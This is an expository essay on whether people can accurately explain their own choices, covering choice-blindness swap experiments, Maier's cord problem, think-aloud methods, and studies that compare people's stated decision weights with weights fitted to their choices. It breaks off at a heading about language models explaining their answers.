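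The raters failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Wu then had several language models compare each typed reason with both answers, and people checked the results.

| What the rater typed | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
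| A reason too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

One rater chose an answer that went into detail about what Columbus wanted to do. The answer swapped in for it did not, but the rater still praised it for that detail. Another rater chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. The replacement wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it for "specific and accurate information".

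The second rater's reason looks like confabulation, but reasons that matched the original choice were more common. Many of these raters therefore seem to have explained their original choice even with something else in front of them, an interpretation that Johansson and colleagues found strained for faces. The most mundane explanation is that they already had a reason in mind and typed it without rereading the page. If so, they missed the swap because they relied on memory and ignored the screen, which is nearly the reverse of what people usually take choice blindness to show.

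Even a rater who correctly remembers liking the detail about Columbus may have chosen the answer for another reason, such as its length. The categories are also uncertain. Two answers to the same question usually overlap, so a reason can fit both, and language models did most of the sorting.

Nine raters objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed and kept quiet, or realised only when answering the questionnaire. Wu argues that this makes no difference to the companies, which get the same corrupted rating either way. However, what we can learn about self-explanation from the typed reasons depends heavily on which of the two happened.

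### Confabulation, politeness or a change of mind

When a participant chooses a photograph of a dark-haired woman, is handed one of a blonde woman instead, and praises the blonde hair, she may have missed the swap and confabulated. She may have noticed and played along, to be polite or because she thought the task required it. Or she may have come to prefer the second photograph after looking at it. In that case, the blonde hair may really be why she likes it now, though it was not her reason for choosing.

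Several of Grassi and colleagues' participants seem to have changed their minds. One said that both pictures looked similar but that "this one - it looks more vivid", and later correctly marked the pair as swapped. People in both experiments also objected less often when they had been unsure of their choice, as one would expect if some of them hardly minded which picture they got.

The swaps can also influence later preferences. Wu cites one study in which people's later choices between faces followed the swap, and another in which reversed answers to political questions shifted voting intentions. These studies don't show when the change happened. A participant who confabulated a reason for liking the blonde might have talked herself into liking her. The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett think participants may change their choice without realising it, whereas Grassi and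 colleagues think they usually know.

Asking the participant which picture she originally picked and which she prefers now would help to separate these possibilities. The experimenter would need to ask both questions after her explanation and before mentioning any swaps.

| What the participant did | Picture she says she picked | Picture she now prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap and played along | The original | The original |
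| Noticed the swap and changed her mind | The original | The swapped one |
| Missed the swap and confabulated | The swapped one | Either |

Someone who changed her mind without realising it would say that she had picked the swapped picture and preferred it, and someone who confabulated might say the same. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would also have to measure her preference after the swap but before she gave any reasons. Participants would need a motive to say honestly which picture they had picked, such as a payment for naming the right one, because someone who had been playing along might otherwise continue.

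Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2008), in *From change blindness to choice blindness*, come closest to asking the first question. They swapped pictures of faces and abstract patterns, then tested people's memory of what they had chosen. Participants often remembered the substituted picture as their own choice. This is evidence that those participants, at least, weren't just accepting the swap out of politeness, and it fits either confabulation or an unnoticed change of mind. In the study by Grassi and colleagues, participants mostly remembered which photographs of scenes had been swapped, though only after learning that there had been swaps. Scenes are easier to remember than abstract patterns or strangers' faces, so both results may be right.

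Vogel also scanned people's brains while they gave reasons for choices they had not made, and found activity in the network that people use to make sense of others. Carruthers would expect this, but he would also expect the network to be active when people explain choices they really made, and this result alone does not show that.

The most convincing case of confabulation would be someone who is watching for swaps, misses one, and then describes what she liked about a picture she had turned down. Even she may have known her reasons while choosing and forgotten them by the time the experimenter asked. Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues tried to prevent this by guiding people back through their choice in an interview before asking them to justify it.

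## Asking during the decision, or asking more carefully

People can fail to identify the source of an idea even when an experimenter asks them within moments. In a problem-solving study published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier gave people a hint, watched them use it, and then asked where their idea had come from.

Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords lay around the room, and people easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. After each solution, Maier told them to find another. The hardest was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. Most people could not think of this on their own.

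When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords in motion. The person typically started building a pendulum within 45 seconds, and Maier immediately asked how the idea had come. In Nisbett and Wilson's retelling, people said it had just dawned on them or was the only thing left. A psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees, and that the image and the complete solution had appeared together. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord.

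Maier also gave some participants a decoy hint. Before he set the other cord moving, he twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. All of these participants said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the moving cord had not.

They were almost certainly wrong about the moving cord, because someone who has been stuck for several minutes and finds the answer within a minute of seeing a cord swing very probably got it from the cord. They were less clearly wrong about the decoy, the twirling weight. It was useless as a hint in general, but people who saw both hints may have got the idea of using a weight from the decoy and the idea of swinging it from the cord.

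People's first answers are more defensible. "It just dawned on me" is true but incomplete, and the professor may really have pictured the monkeys. The moving cord could have prompted both the image and the solution. These people described what they had been conscious of and left out the cause. The mathematician Henri Poincaré did the same when he wrote that an idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead to it. Nisbett and Wilson also caution that Maier's problem was spatial, and that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

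### What people can say while they think

Maier asked people his question only after they had solved the problem. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out a theory of what people can report and when. They argue that psychologists who rely on what people say need a theory of how people come to say it, just as physicists who weigh an object need at least a rough theory of the balance.

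In their model, a person holds whatever she is attending to in short-term memory and can say it aloud. If it is an image rather than words, she has to find words for it, which takes extra work but requires no new information. Other tasks involve more than putting current thoughts into words. A driver who has to mention every hazard he sees must keep checking whether what he notices counts as one. Someone who has to give her reasons may never have attended to them, in which case she has to work them out.

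For example, suppose a researcher asks Ana to multiply 36 by 24 in her head and to say whatever comes to mind as she works. She might say, "Thirty-six fours, a hundred and forty-four. Thirty-six twos, seventy-two, so seven hundred and twenty. Eight hundred and sixty-four." Her friend might say, "Thirty-six times twenty-five, nine hundred. Take away thirty-six. Eight hundred and sixty-four." They get the same answer, but their words show that they used different methods.

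The researcher can check people's descriptions of their methods against their mistakes. If Ana forgets that the 2 in 24 stands for twenty, she will add 72 to 144 and get 216. If her friend subtracts 24 by mistake, he will get 876. When people's errors on other sums fit the method they described, it is hard to believe they made the description up.

Neither of them has said how "a hundred and forty-four" came to mind, or why they chose one method over the other. If the researcher asks Ana why she split 24 into twenty and four, she may say that round numbers are easier. That is sensible and may be true, but she may not have thought it at the time. By asking for an explanation, the researcher has gone from collecting what was in her short-term memory to collecting what she can infer about herself.

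Ericsson and Simon make a similar distinction between two answers about problem solving. Someone who merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals gives weak evidence, because she could agree without remembering anything. But if she immediately names particular goals that suit the problem and fit other evidence about how she solved it, she very likely remembers them.

People can give useful reports afterwards, especially if the researcher asks soon and asks about particular thoughts. But many researchers wait until the end of a long series of tasks to ask something like "How did you do these tasks?" By then people remember few details of any one task, and with practice they may have come to do some steps automatically, leaving little to remember. They have to piece together a general account from what they can recall. Asking why they acted as they did invites still more inference.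 Ericsson and Simon think the studies that found inaccurate reports did so because the experimenters asked for information that the participants had never attended to.

This supports people's reports of their thoughts, but it also supports much of what Nisbett and Wilson said about causes. On this model, no question will retrieve an influence that never entered someone's short-term memory. One of Maier's participants, thinking aloud, might have remarked that the cord was moving, but she might equally have been silent until she said "a pendulum".

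Thinking aloud might also alter the thinking. Ericsson and Simon conclude from their review of experiments that it does so only when the instructions make people put into words something they would not otherwise have attended to. If they are right, Ana can voice her thoughts as she does the sum without changing her method, but if she has to justify every step, she may switch to a method that is easier to defend.

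The rule is harder to apply to a choice between two faces. Someone doing a sum can just say the numbers she has in mind, but someone who simply likes one face better may have almost nothing in mind to say. If a researcher urges her to keep talking, even without asking for a reason, she may start looking for features to mention, which she would not otherwise have done.

### Interviewing people before they see the swap

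Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, are more optimistic about what people can recover afterwards. They believe that people don't notice much of their own thinking as it happens, but that a trained interviewer can help them recall it.

They tested this with the Lund group's card trick and photographs, planning three swaps for each of 30 management and engineering students. For two of the swaps, students turned over the card straight away and said why they had chosen it, as in the original experiment. For the remaining swap, the card stayed face down while an interviewer questioned the student for 17 to 45 minutes about the choice, which had taken about three seconds.

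The interviewer began by asking the student to go back to the moment of choosing, to hear the experimenter's question again and see the two pictures as they had looked then. The interviewer then asked what had happened next and how, but never why. If a student said she had started with the eyes, the interviewer might ask whether she had seen only the eyes or the whole face. Whenever a student drifted into general remarks about how he chose, the interviewer brought him back to this one choice. The student turned over the card only at the end.

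| What the student did | After an interview (25 swaps) | Without an interview (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Objected on seeing the card | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Later said something had been odd and clearly identified the card | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| Identified the card later, but less clearly | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Never detected the swap | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

In all, students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. (Elsewhere the paper counts 24 and 46 swaps, which makes little difference.)

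Students noticed more swaps after an interview, even though the chosen face had been out of sight for at least 17 minutes, compared with about two seconds without an interview. If students miss swaps because they quickly forget the faces, they should have missed more after the longer delay. Many of those who praised the wrong face could probably have remembered the right one if they had tried. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that they did not try because they trusted the experimenter, and because being asked "why" led them to justify the choice by describing the picture in front of them.

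But a long interview could also make students suspicious. The interviewer spent up to 45 minutes on a single card and kept it face down throughout. When the experimenters revealed the trick and asked which faces they had swapped, one student answered, "This was when you asked me a lot of questions". A student could say this without having noticed anything, by guessing that so much attention had a purpose. Such guesses cannot explain why eight students objected on seeing the card. The difference between 32% and 10% is therefore safer evidence than the one between 80% and 33%, though it depends on only 13 objections.

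Any suspicion seems to have faded. For 12 students, the third swap was an ordinary one that came after the interview. None of them objected on seeing the card, and only two identified it later. However, the experimenters had stopped the experiment for anyone who objected to an earlier swap, so these 12 may have been the least observant or the most reluctant to speak up.

The interviewer also knew which cards were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who did not know, but wanted to follow the original experiment, in which one person handled the cards and asked the questions. They checked that the interviewer had suggested nothing about the faces. They also argue that an interviewer who hoped for detections could only help students remember better, which was the purpose of the interview. This argument is unconvincing, because an interviewer's manner can also make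 students suspicious. As the paper describes the design, every interview was followed by a swapped card. If the experimenters had also interviewed students about cards that were not swapped, they could have found out how often half an hour of close questioning leads someone to reject the right face.

To notice a swap, a student needs to know which face she chose, but not why she chose it. Even if the interview worked only by improving memory, students could have remembered the faces and still reconstructed their reasons. So the high detection rate doesn't show that their descriptions of how they had chosen were reliable, which is what Petitmengin and colleagues infer from it.

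Some of their other results support the descriptions. Choices that students described as easy had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those they described as difficult 4.5 seconds. Some students said they compared features one by one, or laid one face over the other in their minds like tracing paper. Others said they went by feeling, for example by imagining how a woman would react if they said hello. Most of the students who detected the swap reported comparing features, at least in part, while those who never detected it reported going by feeling. We would expect this if the descriptions were true, because comparing features should leave a clearer memory of the face. But students who happened to remember the face well may instead have found more features to talk about.

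One interview shows how hard it is to judge such descriptions. A student called Rodolphe had chosen between two women's faces in two seconds. He said that when he saw the first woman, he told himself the other would need something special to compete with her. The interviewer asked whether he had said this in his head or whether something else had happened. After a pause, Rodolphe said it had been mostly a reflex, and then that he had not put it into words at all. He may have remembered more accurately the second time and dropped a plausible story, or he may have changed his account because he took the question to mean that something was wrong with it. The interviewer had offered him another way to describe his thinking, though without suggesting anything about the faces.

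### Processes that people might learn to notice

In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) proposes a reason why this kind of guidance could work. In a famous experiment by Simons and Chabris, people absorbed in a task failed to notice a gorilla walking through the scene, though they would have seen it easily had they paid attention. Morris suggests that people miss some of their own mental processes in the same way, and calls this internal inattentional blindness.

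Someone who concludes that homicide is common because examples come to mind easily is using what psychologists call the availability heuristic. People are often unaware of using it, but Morris thinks that with practice they might notice themselves doing so. He doesn't expect them to notice how their memory found the examples, and there is little reason to think that anyone could become aware of the computations behind seeing depth.

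If he is right, the 1977 experiments showed what untrained people fail to report, but not how much of it they could learn to report. Therapists and meditation teachers assume that people can learn this, and their clients often say they have. But Morris points out that even many anecdotes are not good evidence. Some clinical researchers think therapy gives people a helpful but not necessarily accurate story about themselves.

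The experimental evidence is thin, as Morris acknowledges. Hahn and colleagues asked people to attend to their implicit attitudes, the spontaneous evaluations that psychologists usually measure by how fast people sort words and pictures. People could then report these attitudes fairly accurately, although other studies had found that people were surprised by their test results. This is a good example of attention helping people notice something about themselves, but an attitude is different from the process that leads to a choice.

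Carpenter and colleagues had people make visual judgments and rate their confidence in each one, then gave them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People became better at telling when they were right, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. Baird and colleagues found that meditation training also improved some confidence judgments. People may have gained a better view of their own thinking, or they may have learned to infer their accuracy from other signs, such as how long they took to answer. Neither kind of training taught them to explain their decisions.

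Morris suggests a test that would help rule out inference. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but they usually deny that familiarity has affected them. A researcher could train them to attend to their thoughts in general, without mentioning familiarity, and then ask again. If they now reported the effect, they might have noticed it, or they might have inferred it from a new causal theory. To help distinguish these, the researcher could use the fact that the effect disappears when people see the same thing many times in a row, which hardly anyone would guess. People who had learned to notice the effect should stop reporting it in that condition, while people relying on a theory should still report it. Morris would also give observers the same training and compare how much each group improved.

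If such training failed, the result would be hard to interpret. The processes may last only tenths or hundredths of a second, and people have to attend to them and the task at the same time. Morris therefore expects that telling people to look inward will not be enough, so a defender of his hypothesis could always respond to a failure by saying that people needed more training.

A success could be ambiguous too. By Ericsson and Simon's rule, getting people to attend to something they would otherwise have ignored changes their thinking. A trained person who notices that a tune merely feels familiar may discount the feeling and like the tune less. She would then know how she judges tunes now, but the training would have changed how she judges them.

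### How giving reasons changes a preference

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found evidence that looking for reasons can change what people prefer. In their first study, 49 college students tasted several brands of strawberry jam. Some first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams, and their preferences agreed less with experts' ratings than the other students' did. The other students' preferences were very similar to the experts', according to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching page about the study.

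In the second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler explain the two results differently. People who analyse their reasons may focus on poor criteria and then choose by them. Suppose a taster prefers one jam for an overall flavour that she can't describe. When asked for her reasons, she looks for something she can put into words and says she likes the lumps of fruit in the other jam. That gives her a reason to rate the other jam higher. People who instead rate every attribute of every option find something good and something bad about nearly everything, so their judgments become more moderate and the options seem more alike.

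The same thing could happen to Ana before she signs for a flat. Her original weights, 0.3 for size and 0.7 for closeness to the station, favour the small flat. Suppose her friend asks what she is looking for. She finds it easy to talk about visitors, bookshelves and a proper table, but has little to say about a short walk. If this raises her weight for size to 0.6 and lowers her weight for closeness to 0.4, the large flat comes out ahead, by 5.6 to 5.4, even though neither flat's scores for size and closeness have changed.

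When Ana says that size matters most to her, she misdescribes the preference she had before her friend asked. But if she then takes the large flat, her answer correctly describes her choice. A researcher who saw only the conversation and the signed lease would conclude that she already knew what she wanted, although her answer became true only because the question changed her decision.

It is harder to say whether the change is for the worse. Experts may be good judges of whether a jam is well made, but a student who likes a jam they rate poorly is not mistaken about what she enjoys. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons does not by itself show harm, since the new attitude might be better informed and less impulsive. But they suggest that the change can have bad consequences, because they assume that people left to themselves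 often form satisfactory preferences.

Some people want their reasons to determine their decision. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* quotes Benjamin Franklin's advice to the scientist Joseph Priestley to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, add arguments for and against over three or four days, and then see where the balance lies. If Priestley followed this method, he could explain his decision by pointing to the sheet. But he might have decided better without it if the arguments easiest to write down were not the ones that mattered most to him.

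The jam study shows the risk of asking "why" too early. It is not evidence against thinking aloud, because the students had to look for reasons rather than just say what was already on their minds. Petitmengin's students had already pointed to a face when the interview began, so the questions could not change that choice, though they could change how the students felt about the face. In a study with many choices, even a question asked after each one may affect the next. Someone who has just said that she cares about size may go on to choose larger flats, which would make her answers look more accurate than if the researcher had waited until she had made all her choices.

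## Choosing homes and films: evidence that people often know how they chose

Researchers can keep their questions from influencing choices by collecting all the choices first. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic gave two stockbrokers 11 facts from Standard & Poor's reports about each of a series of stocks and had them rate each stock's growth potential. From ratings like these, a researcher can work out how much each fact counted and compare the result with the broker's own account.

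The usual calculation assumes that people add up an option's good and bad points, giving some more weight than others. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, give the formula for such a weighted sum. An option with k attributes has the value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ is the option's score on the first attribute, w₁ is that attribute's weight, and so on. The researcher knows the scores and the person's ratings, and looks for the weights that best reproduce the ratings. The person also states her own weights, often by dividing 100 points among the attributes.

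Early comparisons seemed to show that people knew little about how they made judgments. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimate the importance of minor factors and underestimate the few that matter most. In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, students judged the prospects of many developing countries, given four facts about each. Afterward, 98% said they had used all four facts, but according to the weights fitted to their judgments, only 26% had.

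### Problems with the fitted weights

Some of this apparent ignorance came from the statistics used to measure it. Suppose someone gives three independent factors weights of 60, 30 and 10, and reports those weights accurately. One common index measures each factor's share of the variation in her ratings, which depends on the square of its weight. That index gives about 78, 20 and 2, so she seems to have exaggerated the two minor factors. According to John and Edwards, the weights that Slovic's stockbrokers stated agreed closely with an index that did not square the effects, while one that squared them gave more extreme weights.

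Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to work out how someone makes judgments, one by the researcher and one by the person herself, and that either can fail. He tested the researcher's method on a known formula, which used seven facts about applicants to predict whether a university would offer them a place. When he analysed the formula's predictions in the usual way, only five of the facts appeared to count. Someone who had followed the formula and truthfully said so would have seemed to overestimate how much information she used.

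The fitted weights also depend on the options offered. If every flat in a study is within two minutes' walk of the same station, closeness will hardly affect Ana's choices and will get almost no weight, however much she cares about it. If the large flats also have the good kitchens, nobody can tell from her choices whether she wanted the space or the kitchen.

People may not be adding up weighted facts. In a study Rakow describes, mental health practitioners picked the description that best fitted how they assessed patients, and many picked one in which the facts they looked at next depended on what they had already found. Someone who judges this way can't accurately describe how she does it by dividing 100 points among a fixed list of facts. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) defend weighted sums as useful models of judgment even where they don't match the mental operations behind it.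 But a model can predict people's judgments well without being a fair standard for their self-explanations. Doherty and colleagues also separate the systematic variation in someone's judgments from the unsystematic part, which the facts in front of her don't explain, so even a perfect description of her weights would leave that part unexplained.

By 1978, John and Edwards thought Slovic and Lichtenstein's conclusion was no longer justifiable, if it ever had been. In one of the studies they review, Cook and Stewart asked people to rate applicants for graduate school. The weights people stated accounted for 53% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 39% for equal weights and 66% for the best-fitting ones. The stated weights thus achieved about half of the possible improvement over equal weights. In a field study by Huber and colleagues, 30 job seekers said how much they cared about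 five features of a job. The stated weights ranked the job they later took first in 18 cases, compared with 9 for weights calculated from their ratings of job descriptions.

Experience did not necessarily help. In another study that John and Edwards review, the average weights students stated for investments correlated .79 with the fitted weights, but the correlation for stockbrokers was only .34. Slovic suggested that the brokers had come to judge stocks more or less automatically, much as Ericsson and Simon would expect of people with long practice.

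People may also know how much weight they give each factor without being able to state it as a number. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) had students judge possible room-mates, and found that students could pick out their own policies from among other people's far more often than by chance. Doctors may find this harder. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own prescribing policies among their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had calculated. A doctor who fails to recognise her calculated policy may therefore have trouble with the format rather than with knowing her reasons for prescribing.

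### One choice made in four ways

Suppose Ana is comparing two more flats and cares about the kitchen as well as size and closeness to the station. Each attribute gets a score out of 10.

| Attribute | Ana's weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the station | 0.6 | 7 | 5 |
| Size | 0.3 | 3 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 4 | 5 |

If she uses the weighted sum, flat A gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.5 and flat B gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9, so she takes flat B. But if she goes only by closeness, the attribute that matters most to her, she compares 7 with 5 and takes flat A.

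Another shortcut is to give every attribute she cares about the same weight, in which case flat B wins by 18 to 14. Or she could look only at which flat is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much, and add up the weights of the attributes each flat wins. Flat A then gets 0.6 for closeness and flat B gets 0.4 for size and kitchen together, so she takes flat A.

In all four cases, Ana could truthfully say that closeness mattered to her at least as much as anything else. Her friend could not predict her choice from that, and Ana could know it without knowing which method she had used. A single choice doesn't reveal the method either, because she could take flat B whether she used the weighted sum or counted everything equally. These two methods would lead to different choices if flat A scored 9 for closeness instead of 7. The weighted sum would then favour flat A by 6.7 to 5.9, but counting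 everything equally would still favour flat B by 18 to 16.

People also choose inconsistently, so researchers estimate how likely each choice is. A standard formula gives the probability of choosing flat B as

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_B − V_A)))

where β is larger the more reliably someone picks the option she values more. If β is 2, Ana takes flat B 69% of the time when it is ahead by 0.4, and 98% of the time when it is ahead by 2.

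### A hundred choices each

Morris and colleagues used such formulas in five studies with 723 people who made choices ("deciders") and 421 observers. Deciders saw 100 pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. An on-screen table described both options by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for films. Deciders had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The film choices had a small consequence, since each person had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Deciders were asked to pay attention to how they were choosing but were not told that they would have to report on it.

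Afterwards, deciders rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about, and named the one they had used most. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts in Ana's example and said how well each described their choices: using a single attribute, counting all the relevant attributes equally, and noticing only which option was better on each attribute.

These shortcuts can be combined to some extent, which gives five methods besides the full weighted sum. For each decider, Morris and colleagues used the 100 choices to calculate the best-fitting weights under all six methods and the probability of each method. A flexible method can fit almost any set of choices, so the calculation penalises flexibility. They tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered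 their weights almost perfectly.

Only about 40% of the real participants had used the full weighted sum, the method that earlier studies of this kind had assumed everyone used.

| Result | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
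| Deciders who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations show whether someone's stated weights rose and fell with her fitted ones across the nine attributes. Overstating every weight by the same amount would not change the correlation, so Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between stated and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for the homes and 0.21 for the films.

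Deciders were less accurate about their methods. They identified the right one of six possible methods two to three times as often as the 17% or so expected from guessing, but most still got at least one shortcut wrong. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who scored higher on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were no more accurate than others.

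Morris and colleagues described the homes studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of .44 for the weights. Only three predicted .80, and nobody predicted more. But their prediction that 36% of people would describe their method correctly was almost exactly right. The scientists may not have foreseen how many people would simplify the task by using one attribute, but people who used several also did much better on the weights than predicted. The film result of .57 was closer to the scientists' prediction for the weights.

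### What the observers could and could not work out

Each observer followed one decider through all 100 choices, from either the first homes study or the film study. The observer saw each pair for seven seconds, learned which option the decider had picked, and clicked on that option. At the end, the observer answered the same questions about the decider. Morris and colleagues gave observers, but not deciders, higher pay for greater accuracy.

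The observers' stated weights correlated about .63 with the fitted ones for the homes and .32 for the films, well below the deciders' .80 and .57. Deciders were also 24–35% more likely than observers to describe the whole method correctly, but the evidence for this second advantage is weaker. In each study, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time, and the film deciders were not reliably more accurate than observers on another measure of accuracy about methods.

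The observers saw the same 100 choices as the deciders, so both had plenty of opportunity to notice a pattern. The deciders' advantage therefore cannot have come just from noticing which options they had picked. MacCoun's observers almost matched the people they watched, but his study was much smaller.

Still, an observer learns less from a choice than the person making it does. Ana knows that she hesitated over one pair and chose easily in the next, and she may remember looking at the kitchen first. These impressions could help her work out her weights even if she never observed herself weighing anything. Carruthers would count them as more evidence for her to interpret.

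The table on the screen also made the task easier, because it listed everything that could count as a reason. This may well explain part of the high accuracy of both deciders and observers, but it cannot explain why deciders did better, since observers had the same list. When Ana walks around a real flat, she may respond to the light or the smell of the stairs without thinking of them as attributes. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has spelled out for them, and that people may weigh attributes differently in such a task than when they really move house.

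About half of the deciders in the homes studies, and 15% of those in the film study, used only one attribute. Someone who decides early on to take whichever home is larger can get a correlation of 1 just by remembering that decision. Comparing deciders with observers helps, because observers could also spot such a simple pattern, but a more direct check is to leave out the people who used one attribute. As the table shows, this lowers the averages only slightly. The other deciders also did more than report which attributes they had ignored. Without the attributes to which people gave almost no weight, the averages were .75 and .80 for homes and .51 for films.

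The scoring may have made the reports of people who used one attribute look more accurate than they were. Morris and colleagues took an average of the ratings, ticks and single answers, weighted by how probable the corresponding methods were. From their description, someone whose choices pointed to a single attribute seems to have been scored mainly on which one she named, even if she had also said she cared about several others. They report that other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results.

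### Knowing what one wants

Ana could probably have given fairly accurate weights before she saw any of the pairs of flats. If she knows that she would hate a long walk and hardly ever cooks, she can predict that closeness will matter a lot to her and the kitchen very little. After 100 choices she could give the same answer by reasonably assuming that she had chosen what she wanted. An observer who had never met her would have to infer those preferences from her choices, and would estimate the weights less accurately.

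On this explanation, Ana knows her desires better than the observer does, but she need not know how she decided. Nichols and Stich would expect this, since they think people can detect what they want but have to infer what those desires caused. Nisbett and Wilson could accept it too, since they allowed that someone might know her own tastes better than a stranger does.

Morris and colleagues think a version of this explanation is unlikely to account for everything. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they should have known more about their own tastes. Observers who resembled their decider in age, race and similar characteristics were no better at explaining the decider's choices. The second finding is weak evidence, however, because two women of the same age from the same city can want very different homes. A stricter test would be to ask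 deciders what they wanted some weeks before they chose, and to give observers their answers. If the observers then explained the choices as accurately as the deciders did, the deciders' advantage probably came from knowing their own preferences.

This explanation works less well for the questions about shortcuts. Ana can know that she cares most about closeness without knowing whether she added up the scores or stopped at the first one. Deciders answered these questions more accurately than observers did, which is the best evidence in these studies that people have access to the process itself. But deciders were also least accurate on these questions, and their advantage over observers was smallest.

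The low accuracy may partly reflect the difficulty of telling two of the six methods apart. Both use a single attribute, and they differ only in whether the chooser considers how much better one option is or just that it is better, so they always favour the same home. A researcher can distinguish them only by the chooser's mistakes. If the attribute is size, for example, someone who considers how much larger one home is should make more mistakes between homes of similar size. Many deciders used one attribute, so some may have described their method correctly and still got a lower score. Morris and colleagues similarly regard their accuracy figures as lower bounds, because any failure of the models to capture how people really chose adds noise.

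That argument has limits, because the participants included in the analysis were probably more careful than most people. Morris and colleagues recruited 900 deciders and excluded about a fifth, for reasons such as misunderstanding the questions or admitting that they had paid little attention. They also excluded about 30% of the observers, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain the deciders' advantage.

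### Food choices and short experiments

*What You Bring to the Table*, an undergraduate thesis (Farber, 2026), reports a very different result. Its 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine nutritional and sensory attributes, and also ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had counted most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

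Twenty-seven choices amount to only three per attribute. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices to measure a person's weights and method accurately. If the fitted ranking is mostly noise, even someone who knows exactly what she cares about will seldom match it. More than half of Farber's participants (53.8%) showed no systematic strategy, which could mean that they chose haphazardly or that 27 choices were too few to reveal how they chose.

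But noise in that group alone would not explain the result. If that group matched only by chance, the other participants must have matched about 15% of the time to bring the total to 12.9%, which is still very low unless their measurements were poor too. People may also rank health first because they think it should matter, and then choose what sounds tasty. The thesis is a reason to repeat the homes study with food and many more choices. The thesis had more participants than any one of the homes and film studies, but it is much weaker evidence, because those studies collected almost four times as many choices from each person and tested their own measurements.

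Weaker evidence suggests that people's awareness of how they decide depends on what they are judging. Palo Alto University's *Using Policy Capturing to Map Clinical Competency Data* describes a study of clinicians who used five kinds of information to judge whether people were legally competent. The clinicians knew how much weight they gave some kinds better than others. Morris and colleagues expect people to have more difficulty accurately explaining choices about other people, where they may not want to know about their biases or may know and prefer not to say.

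### Why the shoppers could still be wrong

The deciders reported on attributes they had read about and had some reason to care about. In contrast, nobody had mentioned position to the shoppers who denied that it had affected their choice of stockings, and hardly anyone would want to be guided by it. Morris and colleagues planted no influence of that kind, and comparing deciders with observers cannot show whether people would have noticed one.

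In the same experiment, a person can be right about her weights and wrong about the effect of position. Suppose being on the right of the screen adds half a point to a flat's value for Ana, without her knowing it. Flat B was ahead by 5.9 to 5.5, but if flat A is on the right, A wins by 6.0 to 5.9. Ana would be right that closeness matters twice as much to her as size, but wrong to deny that position had affected her choice. In most pairs, one flat would be ahead by more than half a point, and position would not change her choice.

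The four pairs of stockings were identical, so shoppers could not choose by quality, and even a very small effect of position could determine their choice. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, made sure the two homes in each pair differed substantially on every attribute. They also excluded deciders who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time.

They suggest an experiment to bring the two kinds of study closer together. Subtle visual cues can change how people choose between options with several attributes, in ways that are hard to guess beforehand. If people could accurately report how such a cue had changed their choices, neither their knowledge of what they wanted nor a common causal theory would easily explain their accuracy.

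## Language models that explain their own answers

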